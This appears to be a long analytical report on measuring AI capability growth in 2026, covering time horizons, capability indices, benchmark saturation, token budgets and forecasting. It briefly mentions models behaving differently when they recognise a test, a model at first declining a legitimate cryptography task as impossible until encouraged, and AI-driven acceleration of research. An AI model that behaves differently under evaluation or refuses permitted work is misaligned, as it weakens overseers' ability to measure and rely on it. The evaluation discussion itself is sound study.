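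*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the results while allowing for errors in the timings. An error as large as the usual difference between two people could move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Kwa and colleagues also trust the trend more than any single horizon, because unusually easy tasks in the suite would lengthen every model's horizon but leave the growth from one model to the next about the same.

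Growth in the horizon is still not quite the same as growth in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, estimated the difficulty of tasks for 26 AI systems rather than assuming that each doubling in length adds the same amount of difficulty. Tasks that take two to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for the models. Going from a three-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The leading models made the first of these increases between GPT-4 in 2023 and o1 in late 2024, so some of the rapid growth in those years may have needed only a modest improvement in ability.

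### The newest horizons

In January 2026, METR enlarged its suite. The figures below come from the announcement, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*.

| | Original suite | Version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 170 | 228 |
| Tasks of eight hours or more | 14 | 31 |
| Of those, tasks that METR timed with people | 6 | 5 |
| Doubling time, models since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Doubling time, models since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |
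| Horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 (95% interval) | 4.8 hours (1.8 to 21) | 5.3 hours (2.8 to 12) |

Progress looks faster with the new suite, partly because METR changed the tasks. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, and prefers them overall. A developer watching for an acceleration would first need to rule out changes in the tasks as the cause.

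Models soon reached the limits of the larger suite as well. METR put Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, at about 12 hours. In May it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, at 16 hours or more, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The longest tasks in the suite take people only about 30 hours.

METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. The new suite includes much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. At that pace, the horizon would grow from 12 hours to a 40-hour week in about six months.

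The update also added tasks that require judgement, and the models did much worse on them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff asked models to design new tests and found none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Since reinforcement learning favours checkable tasks, time horizons measured on checkable tasks may be rising faster than general ability.

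### Models and tests on one scale

Epoch AI doesn't need to time anyone. Its Epoch Capabilities Index estimates the difficulty of each test from the scores of the models that took it, and the capability of each model from the tests it took. The method comes from item response theory, which examiners use to compare students who sat different exams. In a common version, the expected score of model m on test b is

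score = σ(α_b · (C_m − D_b))

where C_m is the model's capability, D_b the test's difficulty and α_b the steepness with which scores on that test rise. A computer searches for the values that best fit all the known scores at once. Two models need not have taken any of the same tests, as long as other models and tests link them. For instance, if an old model took tests A and B and a new one took B and C, their scores on B help to place A and C on the same scale.

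Suppose test A has a difficulty of 0, test C has a difficulty of 2, and both have a steepness of 1. As capability increases from 1 to 3, the expected score on A goes from 73% to 95% and the expected score on C from 27% to 73%. A further increase from 3 to 5 adds only 4 points on A but 22 on C. The two increases are equal on the index, but someone who looked only at test A would think progress had almost stopped.

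Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that the best score on its index had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November, it gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a record score of 174. The previous record was 169, held by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. A five-point gain would take more than four months at the earlier rate, and Epoch AI reported that the new score was above trend. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied the record within days.

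These models are still less useful at work than one might expect from such numbers. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested both models and four others on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares horizons extrapolated from the index with internal figures from OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Much of this gap could come from comparing tidy tasks with messy ones, and METR expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable work. But Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted, which a constant difference between tidy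 and messy tasks would not explain.

### Did Anthropic's progress speed up?

In the system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic used its own version of the index to check whether its progress had accelerated. Anthropic combined Epoch AI's public data with internal results, covering about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks. The two sets of data have few models and tests in common, so Anthropic's scores aren't comparable with the public ones.

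Anthropic took only the Claude models that had set a new internal record and fitted two straight lines to their scores over time, one before a chosen breakpoint and one after it. Dividing the later slope by the earlier one gives a slope ratio, which equals 1 if the pace hasn't changed. Anthropic tried each of the three models before Mythos Preview as the breakpoint and got ratios between 1.86 and 4.3.

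The choice of breakpoint matters so much because there are few models. For example, a developer's score might rise by one point a month for a year, and its next model, two months later, might score six points higher. A line from month 12 to the new model rises by three points a month, for a ratio of 3. If the line starts at month 8 instead, it rises by ten points in six months, and the ratio is only about 1.7. Neither calculation can show whether a faster trend has begun or one model was unusually good.

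Anthropic recalculated the ratio without certain groups of benchmarks and models. It also reconstructed the index as it would have looked at each earlier release, to check whether every new model had seemed like a break from the trend at the time. The upward bend remained, but its size varied considerably. Anthropic was most unsure about the choice of benchmarks, because another reasonable selection could have made Mythos Preview look more or less impressive.

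Anthropic wanted to know whether AI had caused the acceleration, since its safety policy sets a threshold at roughly a doubling of the pace of progress through automated research. It gave four reasons for thinking that AI had not caused one:

- Interviews with the researchers responsible for the identifiable gains indicated that they had made their advances without much help from the models of the time.
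- The bend reflects work that Anthropic did before Mythos Preview existed, so it can't show how much that model will speed up later research.
- Staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive, but research also needs computing power for experiments. Anthropic calculated that the overall pace would less than double, and that doubling it would take a productivity gain roughly ten times as large.
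- Early claims of major research contributions by the model had shrunk when the company followed them up, as the previous section described.

Only the first reason explains where the gain came from. Anthropic concedes that it is also the hardest to support in public, because the details are commercially sensitive. If this reason is right, a few human discoveries raised the model's ability in many fields at once. Anthropic would have known what it had changed in training but would still have had to find out what the model could now do.

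Later evidence points to a larger role for AI. In November, METR published the results of an investigation inside Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR found Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. This is consistent with Anthropic's account from April, because METR's estimate includes models that Anthropic built later, with help from Mythos Preview and its successors.

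Including models that Anthropic had not released raised the estimated slope ratio from about 1.7 to 1.9. With only the public models, someone could argue that capability jumped once at Mythos Preview without a lasting change of pace, but the unreleased models made that argument harder to defend. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a commenter refitted METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos Preview followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep as before also fit the data well. Outsiders can't settle the matter because, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

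### When models outgrow the tests

The two kinds of scale fix some of the problems of a saturated test, but they need some tests that the best models can't yet pass. The highest achievable score on an ordinary exam can be well below 100%. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that about 6.5% of the questions in MMLU contain errors, so no model can score much above 93% without cheating. The leading models have all scored between 88% and 93% since 2024, and luck could account for the differences between them.

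Estimates on METR's scale become less precise as models saturate the task suite. Suppose a suite has ten 16-hour tasks and nothing longer. With a slope of 0.7, a model with a 16-hour horizon completes five of them on average, one with a 32-hour horizon completes nearly seven, and one with a 64-hour horizon completes eight. A model that completes seven could easily have any of these horizons. If it completes all ten, the results are consistent with both a moderately long horizon and an extremely long one.

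Opus 4.6 came close to this point. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the model's 95% interval as 5.3 to 66 hours. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have changed an estimate of about 14.5 hours to something like eight or 20. The statistical method also matters more at this level. METR (2026) reported that correcting one modelling mistake cut the estimated horizons of recent models by up to 20%, and those of earlier models by less.

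Anthropic's index has the same weakness. Most of its benchmarks were below Mythos Preview's level, so the model's score had wide error bars. As a result, Anthropic's estimate of the jump it most wanted to measure was also its least precise.

Saturation also takes away a developer's main argument that a model is not yet dangerous, because a benchmark can support an upper limit on capability only while models still fail it. In earlier system cards, Anthropic used failure on a set of AI research tasks as evidence that a model couldn't greatly accelerate research. Mythos Preview exceeded the human thresholds on all of those tasks, and Anthropic acknowledged that the tasks no longer provided such evidence. It relied mainly on what employees had observed while using the model instead.

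Harder tests are slow and expensive to make. METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so Lee calculates that timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost $8,000 or more. Many good programmers would have to leave their jobs to take part. Timing two people on each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours would need 3,200 hours of skilled work, even if everybody succeeded. Models also keep improving while the tests are being made. METR and Epoch AI developed a set of long programming tasks called MirrorCode, which models seem to have partly saturated before it was finished.

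### A test built to resist preparation

A rising score can also mean that a developer has trained its models on similar tasks. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 tasks lay in the range of lengths that mattered most for the leading models of the time, so one or two extra successes could noticeably lengthen a model's horizon. Most of those tasks involved hacking competitions or machine learning, which OpenAI has said it targets when training its coding models. Such training may make commercial sense, but the resulting rise in horizon would exaggerate the models' improvement in other fields.

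The ARC-AGI-3 test is designed to be hard to prepare for. It puts a model in unfamiliar, game-like environments without instructions, and the model has to explore each one to work out the rules and the goal. When the ARC Prize Foundation introduced the test in *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026), people could solve all the environments, while the leading AI models scored under 1%.

Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. ARC Prize verified the perfect score. His *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, from the same month, reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup. The adapted setup raised GPT-6.2 Astra's score by about 30 percentage points, enough to make it appear to be ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 instead of behind.

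Unfamiliar environments prevent a model from memorising the answers, but a developer can still train it on similar games. The rise is strong evidence that models have become much better at working out unfamiliar rules in this kind of environment. It is less clear how far that skill extends to unfamiliar problems at work, given the results on Epoch AI's own tasks in the same month.

ARC-AGI-3 also gave very little warning, going from too hard to nearly solved in at most eight months. A model one training run away from success and a model nowhere near it could both have scored under 1% in March. Very hard tests are as uninformative as very easy ones, so a developer needs tests on which its current models score somewhere in the middle.

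### What trend data can detect

Combined measures are good at detecting a broad shift if it lasts long enough. Suppose the time horizon has been doubling every four months and starts to double every two. After four months, the newest model's time horizon is twice what the old trend predicted, and after eight months it is four times. The interval for Opus 4.5 on the enlarged suite ran from about half to 2.3 times the estimate, so a twofold difference could be an error, but a fourfold one probably couldn't. Comparing models on the same tasks removes some of the shared error and may reveal the shift sooner. Detection could take longer with an interval as wide as the one for Opus 4.6.

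Outsiders also get the results late. METR needs at least one to two weeks to evaluate a model and doesn't evaluate every important release. Its graph plots models by the date their developers announced them, which can be well after the models gained their abilities. METR published its estimate for the early version of Mythos Preview ten weeks after Anthropic's staff had begun using the model widely. Anthropic could have detected a shift earlier, because it had the model's checkpoints and received METR's findings before the announcement.

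Trend data are much worse at detecting one new ability. If no test covers the ability, the index doesn't change, however important the ability is. No general index would have revealed that GPT-4's base model could identify authors from their writing. Even if one test in a set of 40 covers a new ability and its score rises from zero to 100%, the simple average rises by only 2.5 points. Epoch AI showed how far Mythos Preview had jumped in writing exploits by combining benchmarks on that one subject, which somebody first had to consider worth testing.

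A large set of tests can also miss a general capability if they all use the same inadequate elicitation. Before chain-of-thought prompting, GPT-3's scores would have underestimated its reasoning on every test, even if they followed a smooth trend. Once users had discovered and spread better prompts, a graph of the best scores would have turned upwards even if no developer had trained a better model.

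Testing software can affect modern models' measured capability. When METR switched to new software, GPT-4o's estimated time horizon on the original tasks fell from 9.2 to 6.0 minutes, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164 minutes. Much of that could be noise, but METR found that GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better with the old software, probably because its scaffold suited them.

Developers can check whether earlier tests missed a general capability by retesting older models whenever they adopt a better elicitation method. If only the new model improves, its training probably gave it something the old one lacked. If the old model also improves on many unrelated tests, it had a latent general capability that the earlier tests missed.

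## What developers and institutes test, and what they miss

A developer can notice an unexpected ability at several stages, from the first checkpoints to public use. Early tests are quick and cheap but cover few abilities. Trials with experts and long independent runs can reveal much more, but they take days to months, and the model may already be in use before they finish.

### From the first checkpoints to everyday use

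Developers can run automated tests on checkpoints while training continues, which is the earliest they could notice a broad jump in ability. Anthropic saw signs of one while training Claude Mythos Preview. However, early checkpoints are hard to test well. A base model may fail a task simply because it continues the text of the prompt instead of following the instructions in it.

A test result also applies only to the checkpoint that produced it. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports that one checkpoint of Mythos Preview failed AISI's industrial simulation and a different one later succeeded. A developer that tests one checkpoint and releases a later one may therefore release untested abilities.

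Post-training usually teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests. Most tests count a refusal as a failure, so a model that can write an exploit but declines gets the same score as one that can't. Developers can avoid this by testing a version without refusal training. This works well for finding abilities that users could reach by getting around refusals, but only in subjects that someone has thought to test. If the developer makes this version before the last round of training, it will also lack any abilities that round adds.

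Trials with people measure what someone can do with the model's help. Typically, one group attempts a task with the model and another without it. Such a trial can catch an ability that appears only when a person asks good follow-up questions or corrects the model's mistakes. But it is slow, as the trial of GPT-4's help with biological attacks showed, and the developer may have replaced the model before the results arrive.

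Outside testers such as AISI and METR have their own private tests, so they may find something the developer did not look for. But they depend on the developer for access and often have little time. In two weeks, they could complete only five 60-hour runs one after another. They can run many tasks in parallel, but they still have to decide in advance which ones deserve such long runs.

Once employees start using a model internally, they give it long, untidy jobs that no test contains. This is probably the best chance to notice a general capability such as working independently for long periods. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, which is less of a problem in ordinary use. But staff mostly notice abilities that help with their own work, so at an AI company they would probably spot an improvement in programming much sooner than one in law or chemistry.

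### What triggers a test

Many developers have published safety frameworks, policies for identifying and managing severe risks from their models. Some laws now require large developers to have one. Early frameworks tied new tests to growth in "effective compute", which is the computing power used in training, adjusted for improvements in training methods. OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, called for tests whenever effective compute more than doubled. Google DeepMind's, from May 2024, aimed for tests at every sixfold increase and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. Anthropic's October 2024 policy set its thresholds at a fourfold increase or six months of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation. All three companies have since revised their frameworks.

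Leaving aside the time limits, a 64-fold increase in effective compute would trigger about six rounds of tests under OpenAI's rule, three under Anthropic's and two under Google DeepMind's. Better elicitation doesn't count toward any of the compute thresholds, although it can improve performance as much as a large increase in training compute. A new scaffold could therefore add enough ability to justify new tests without triggering any. Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's time limits would lead to a retest, but only after several months.

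Developers have usually justified how hard they try to elicit a model's capabilities by reference to what an attacker could do. In its 2024 policy, Anthropic told testers to assume that someone might steal the model or get around its safeguards. It asked them to test versions without refusal training and consider what a realistic attacker could gain from scaffolds, fine-tuning and expert prompts. In its April 2025 framework, OpenAI similarly called for testing versions that almost never refuse, using the best available scaffolds. This standard makes sense for cyberattacks or biological weapons, but it gives little guidance on how hard to look for a general improvement in planning or research, where there may be no obvious attacker.

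*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 developers on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in AI and in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic), with a median of 18%. A developer that adopted, for each criterion, the best practice found in any of the frameworks would have scored only 54%.

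Most of the developers scored near zero on commitments to look for unknown risks. Their frameworks concentrate on fixed categories, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and don't define a process for detecting anything else. GPT-4's ability to identify authors from their writing, for example, would not clearly belong to either category. Stelling and colleagues also found that developers often use phrases such as "may consider", which make it hard to tell whether they have kept a commitment. The scores cover only written commitments, so a company's actual testing may be better or worse than its score.

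### How much computing power a test allows

Testers usually limit how many tokens a model can use, to keep costs down and make scores comparable. These limits mattered less when models got stuck early. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes how that changed with models released from November 2025. AISI and the security company Irregular gave older and newer models much larger token budgets than usual on their private cyber tasks. Both groups improved, but the newer models made better use of the extra tokens. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

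Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. For a starting budget B₀ and a larger budget B, this gives

S(B) ≈ S(B₀) + g · log₂(B/B₀)

where S is the success rate and g is the gain per doubling. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. The larger budget is about 4.6 doublings away, so g is about 5.4 points. Gaining another 5.4 points would take 100 million tokens. The rule can't hold indefinitely, since success rates can't exceed 100%.

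Token budgets also affect time horizons. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that one recent model's 80% time horizon on cyber tasks rose from about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens to about four hours with 50 million. For models released over the past year, the trend in horizons was about 60% steeper at the larger budget. A tester with a small fixed budget would therefore underestimate both the latest model and the pace of progress. These estimates are rough, partly because the longest task in the suite takes a person only 12 hours. AISI found that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 solved nearly all the longest tasks even with 2.5 million tokens, so the suite can no longer measure the strongest models well.

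The effect arises mainly because longer jobs take more tokens. Across 78 cyber tasks and 211 software tasks, AISI compared the time a skilled person needs with the fewest tokens that any model used to succeed. Token use grew roughly in proportion to human time, or slightly more slowly. An hour-long task took millions of tokens, and AISI estimates that a week's work takes billions. At that rate, even a budget of 50 million tokens would cut off a week-long project near the beginning.

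McFadyen and colleagues studied whether larger budgets help in other fields. They tested six models from OpenAI and Anthropic on five benchmarks. The models had five attempts at each task, both with and without feedback on whether an answer was right. The table compares results at the usual budget, or the top of the usual range, with results at a larger budget.

| Benchmark | Usual budget, in tokens | Larger budget | Average gain, in points |
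|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

Testers already use large budgets on the two software benchmarks, so the small gains there don't show that budgets are unimportant. On HealthBench, the models' scores stopped improving within a very small budget. AISI suggests that extra tokens help most when a model can check its own work, for example by running code.

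The gains on mathematics are less certain, because the FrontierMath sample had only 12 problems and the models differed widely. The scoring was also generous, since a model could submit up to 999 answers per attempt and received credit if any was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added about 25 points when the model received feedback on whether each answer was correct, but only about 9 without that feedback. A user who can't check the answers would get less out of the model than these scores suggest.

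MIRI, a research institute that studies risks from advanced AI, found in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* that performance levelled off past a certain number of tokens in every period it examined. The useful token budget has grown over time, so a limit that was generous for last year's models may be too low for this year's. Testers can look for the point where each new model's performance levels off, though this can also happen because the scaffold handles long runs badly.

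AISI describes choosing a budget by its cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. Suppose a $2 run succeeds 1% of the time, a $20 run 40% and a $100 run 50%. The cost per success is $200, $50 and $200, so $20 runs give the best value. But a developer looking for unexpected abilities should sometimes pay for the $100 runs, because they may solve tasks that cheaper runs never do.

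### A weakness found in 60 hours

HAWK was a method for digital signatures, which computers use to check who sent a message. It was a candidate for a US standard designed to withstand quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* reported that Mythos Preview had found an attack that effectively halved HAWK's key strength. The work took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000.

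Several copies of the model worked together, with access to published research and mathematical software. The researcher who supervised them knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert in this kind of cryptography, and mostly gave advice on organising the work. Two copies investigated the idea behind the attack. One rejected it as infeasible, but the other found a way to make it work, and the two eventually agreed. The attack reduced the expected work of recovering a key for the smallest version of HAWK by a factor of about 67 million, from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸ operations. The Hacker News (2026) reports that HAWK's designers confirmed the attack and withdrew their proposal the day after Anthropic's announcement.

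A test that ended after a few hours would have recorded a failure. The 60 hours include checking the attack, so the key idea must have come sooner, but a promising idea alone would not have counted as a success. The work also cost far more than an ordinary test. Each run in AISI's 50-million-token experiments cost less than $60, and Anthropic spent more than 1,600 times that amount on HAWK. At an average of $10 a run, five attempts at each of the 71 cyber tasks in McFadyen and colleagues' study would cost about $3,550 in total.

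Computing power alone might not have been enough. In a second project, Anthropic asked Mythos Preview to improve the best known attack on a weakened version of AES, a widely used encryption method. At first the model would not work on the problem because it considered progress impossible. A researcher told it that models tend to give up on such problems and need a lot of prompting. After a few more encouraging messages, the model worked for three days and found the main idea for an attack 200 to 800 times faster than earlier ones. It produced about a billion tokens in all. A tester who had accepted the model's first answer would have concluded that it lacked the ability.

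Someone also had to recognise that the model had succeeded. The HAWK attack was easy to check because a program could run it and test whether it recovered the key. The AES attack requires far too much computation to run in full, and two researchers needed nearly a month to be confident that it was correct. When results are this hard to check, part of the delay in detecting an ability comes after the model has done the work.

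Anthropic's staff had used Mythos Preview widely since 24 February, and the company told HAWK's designers about the attack in June. Anthropic therefore found the ability within about four months of internal release, and probably sooner if the ability came with the stronger April version. Anthropic and its academic partners built a standard benchmark for breaking ciphers only after the company had discovered the ability. The published attacks are the strongest that Anthropic found. The model improved on several other methods by less than a factor of ten, so the HAWK result is a poor guide to how often such a search succeeds.

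### Looking for abilities nobody has listed

Developers can use one model to invent tests for another. Lu, Hu and Clune (2025), in *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, call the model that designs the tests the "scientist" and the model that takes them the "subject". Their method repeats five steps:

1. The scientist receives a random selection of earlier tasks.
2. It proposes a new type of task, with instructions, examples and a scoring method.
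3. It checks the proposal for errors and adjusts the difficulty.
4. It discards the task if it is too similar to earlier ones.
5. The subject attempts the task several times, and the system records consistent successes and failures.

With OpenAI's GPT-4o as both scientist and subject, 5,000 rounds produced 1,330 new tasks in 25 broad groups, at about ten cents per task. GPT-4o solved a logic puzzle with 17 clues but failed to carry out three arithmetic operations in sequence. About 20% of the proposals were still new at the end, so there were more tasks left to find. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the scientist and the same subject, the search produced 2,873 tasks, many of them more abstract or creative. A developer that used only GPT-4o as the scientist would have missed many of these.

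Human reviewers judged 92.2% of the GPT-4o tasks they checked to be clear and valid. If that rate holds for the full set, about 100 of the 1,330 tasks were faulty. The automated judge had an F1 score of 0.86, a measure that combines the share of its reported successes that were real with the share of real successes it found. It made more errors in the model's favour than against it, so slightly more than one in seven of its reported successes were wrong by the reviewers' standard. The judge and the reviewers agreed least on very difficult tasks, where a surprising success would matter most.

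One of the successes that Lu and colleagues highlight looks like a false alarm. GPT-4o had to identify a solid object from three views, including a side view of a rectangle with a triangle on top. It answered that the object was a pyramid, which would look like a plain triangle from the side, and gave two different heights for it. But rechecking a reported success takes a developer much less work than thinking of the task. The larger drawback is that all the tasks were short text exercises with a single reply, so the method as tested could not have discovered an ability that takes 60 hours to appear.

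Another approach predicts how a model will do on tasks it hasn't tried. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, wrote 18 scales for what a question demands, such as logical reasoning, knowledge of social science or attention. A language model used the scales to rate 16,108 questions from 63 tasks, mostly from 0 (no demand) to 5 or more. The team then ran 15 models on the questions. A model's ability on each scale is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. For example, a model with a reasoning ability of 4 and a legal knowledge of 2 would probably fail a question that demands 3 in reasoning and 4 in law, and the scales show that legal knowledge is the problem.

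The researchers also trained a program to predict from a question's ratings whether a model would answer it correctly. They scored the program by how often it ranked a question the model solved above one the model failed, so guessing would score 0.5. The average was 0.84 for new questions from familiar tasks, 0.81 for new tasks and 0.75 for new benchmarks. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary of the same work, gives an accuracy of about 88% on new tasks for models such as GPT-4o. That may be a misreading of GPT-4o's ranking score, which was 0.88 on familiar tasks and 0.83 on new benchmarks.

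A developer could use such a profile to list untested tasks that a new model can probably do, then try them. Many of the flagged tasks would be false alarms. A predictor with a ranking score of 0.81 might flag 73% of the tasks a model can do and 27% of those it can't. If the model can do 100 out of 1,000 new tasks, the developer would get 73 correct flags and 243 false ones, but would still have only 316 tasks to check instead of 1,000. Failure on a task that the profile rates as easy would also be informative, because it might mean that the prompt or the scaffold kept the model from showing an ability.

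The predictions were weaker for the strongest models. On new benchmarks, the ranking score for OpenAI's o1 was only 0.71, partly because the collection had too few questions hard enough to make o1 fail. Zhou and colleagues also acknowledge that the collection contains few tasks in which a model has to act and adapt over many steps. The profiles may therefore be more useful for finding overlooked uses of known abilities than for detecting whether a model can work independently for a long time.

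After release, developers can study how people use a model. Anthropic described a system for this, Clio, in December 2024. One model summarises each conversation without personal details, a program groups similar summaries, and a model then names the groups. Analysts can see a new kind of use without listing it beforehand or reading private conversations. But the groups mainly show what people ask for. If thousands of users start requesting mathematical proofs, the group looks much the same whether the proofs are right or wrong, so someone still has to test the model. This method also can't find an ability that no user has tried.

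### How far academic tests lag behind

Independent researchers could catch abilities that developers overlook, especially in specialist fields such as medicine and law. *Frontier Lag*, the audit of academic papers mentioned earlier, examined whether researchers test models capable enough to reveal such abilities. A database search covering January 2022 to April 2026 returned 112,303 papers, of which 18,574 met the criteria for evaluating language models. For 12,668 of these, the audit could compare the models tested with the best one publicly available at the time of the test.

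The median gap was 10.45 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, or roughly nine months of progress at the recent pace of about 14 points a year. The gap has been growing by about four points a year. It includes only the delay before the experiments, and readers see the results later still. Some of the gap comes from choosing a smaller, cheaper model when the same company already offered a better one.

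The nine-month figure depends heavily on estimated dates, because only 18.4% of the papers with full text available stated when the researchers ran their tests. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model with an index score, the median gap was 3.52 points, or about three months. Researchers who report dates may choose models more carefully, so the typical gap could lie between three and nine months.

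Poor elicitation can widen the gap further. *Frontier Lag* illustrates this with nine choices, such as the model, the scaffold and whether the model can use tools. If each choice preserves 90% of the best performance and the effects are independent, only 0.9⁹, or about 39%, remains. Real effects overlap, so this figure is not an estimate. Readers often can't work out the true loss, because only 21.2% of full-text papers on reasoning models stated whether the researchers had switched reasoning on.

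The conclusions in about half of the abstracts were nevertheless about "AI" in general rather than the particular models tested. A doctor who reads that AI fails at a certain diagnosis may have no reason to try a newer model with better tools. The audit included no repeat experiments, so it can't show how many of the reported failures would disappear with the best model and thorough elicitation.

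## What forecasts and expert judgement show about recognising general ability

People who follow AI closely might notice a general rise in ability even when formal tests lag behind. Some evidence of how well they do this comes from forecasts with numbers and dates, and from Anthropic's survey of its staff about a new model.

### How recent forecasts turned out

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of AI progress with the forecasts of several groups. The general public and superforecasters, who have excellent records of predicting world events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, since what they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months. Todd also scored his own forecasts, most of which he had made for a panel he joined in August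 2025.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath | Todd: 32% by end of 2026 | 40% by end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by end of 2026; Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help | Most forecasters: 4% by end of 2025 | 5.7% |
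| Combined annual revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics | Median of over 1,000 AI researchers: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd's forecasts for the first two tests were higher than most people's, so the typical forecaster missed by even more. He had given AI only a 7% chance of solving a major mathematical problem by the end of 2027. He erred partly because progress had sped up in 2024 and he didn't know whether this would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the slow trend and the fast one. He also didn't appreciate that a rise from 2% to 4% on a test can represent as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%.

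Most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have a large effect on GDP or employment. They underestimated AI's capabilities more than its economic effects.

Todd chose which forecasts to discuss, and several depend on the same improvement in reasoning and programming, so they aren't fully independent evidence. Other records are less one-sided. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five prominent predictions by August, and four were too optimistic, including one that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. However, the site tracks the most widely publicised claims, which are more likely to be extreme. Open Philanthropy (2023) mentions a 2021 analysis of 64 AI questions that found weak, inconclusive evidence that forecasts were biased towards faster progress. The recent underestimates may therefore reflect an unusual acceleration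 more than a lasting tendency to expect too little.

### A forecast revised within weeks

Even specialists' forecasts can become outdated quickly. In Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early*, a METR researcher describes forecasting on 14 January 2026 that the best 50% time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a likely range of 15 to 40 hours. At the time of the forecast, the longest horizon METR had measured was about five hours. In February, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours.

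That estimate was very uncertain, so the researcher also looked at individual tasks. Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least once, and four of them reliably. AI agents had also built a web browser and a compiler, projects that would take a person weeks or months. The researcher concluded that after ten more months agents would fail fewer than half of 24-hour tasks, and raised the forecast to over 100 hours. The week-long tasks that GPT-6 Astra reportedly completes are already at the top of the January range.

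### How bad forecasts can lead to missed abilities

The METR researcher made a poor forecast but recognised the new model's ability within weeks. Forecasting concerns what models will be able to do, while recognition concerns what they can do now. However, a forecast usually starts from an estimate of present ability. If the time horizon is H₀ today and doubles every d months, then after t months it will be

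H(t) = H₀ · 2^(t/d)

Suppose a forecaster believes that the horizon is five hours and doubles every four months, which gives 40 hours after a year. If better elicitation would have shown ten hours at the start, and the horizon actually doubles every three months, the true figure after a year is 160 hours. The forecast is too low by a factor of four, because the forecaster underestimated both the starting horizon and its growth rate, and each error halved the result.

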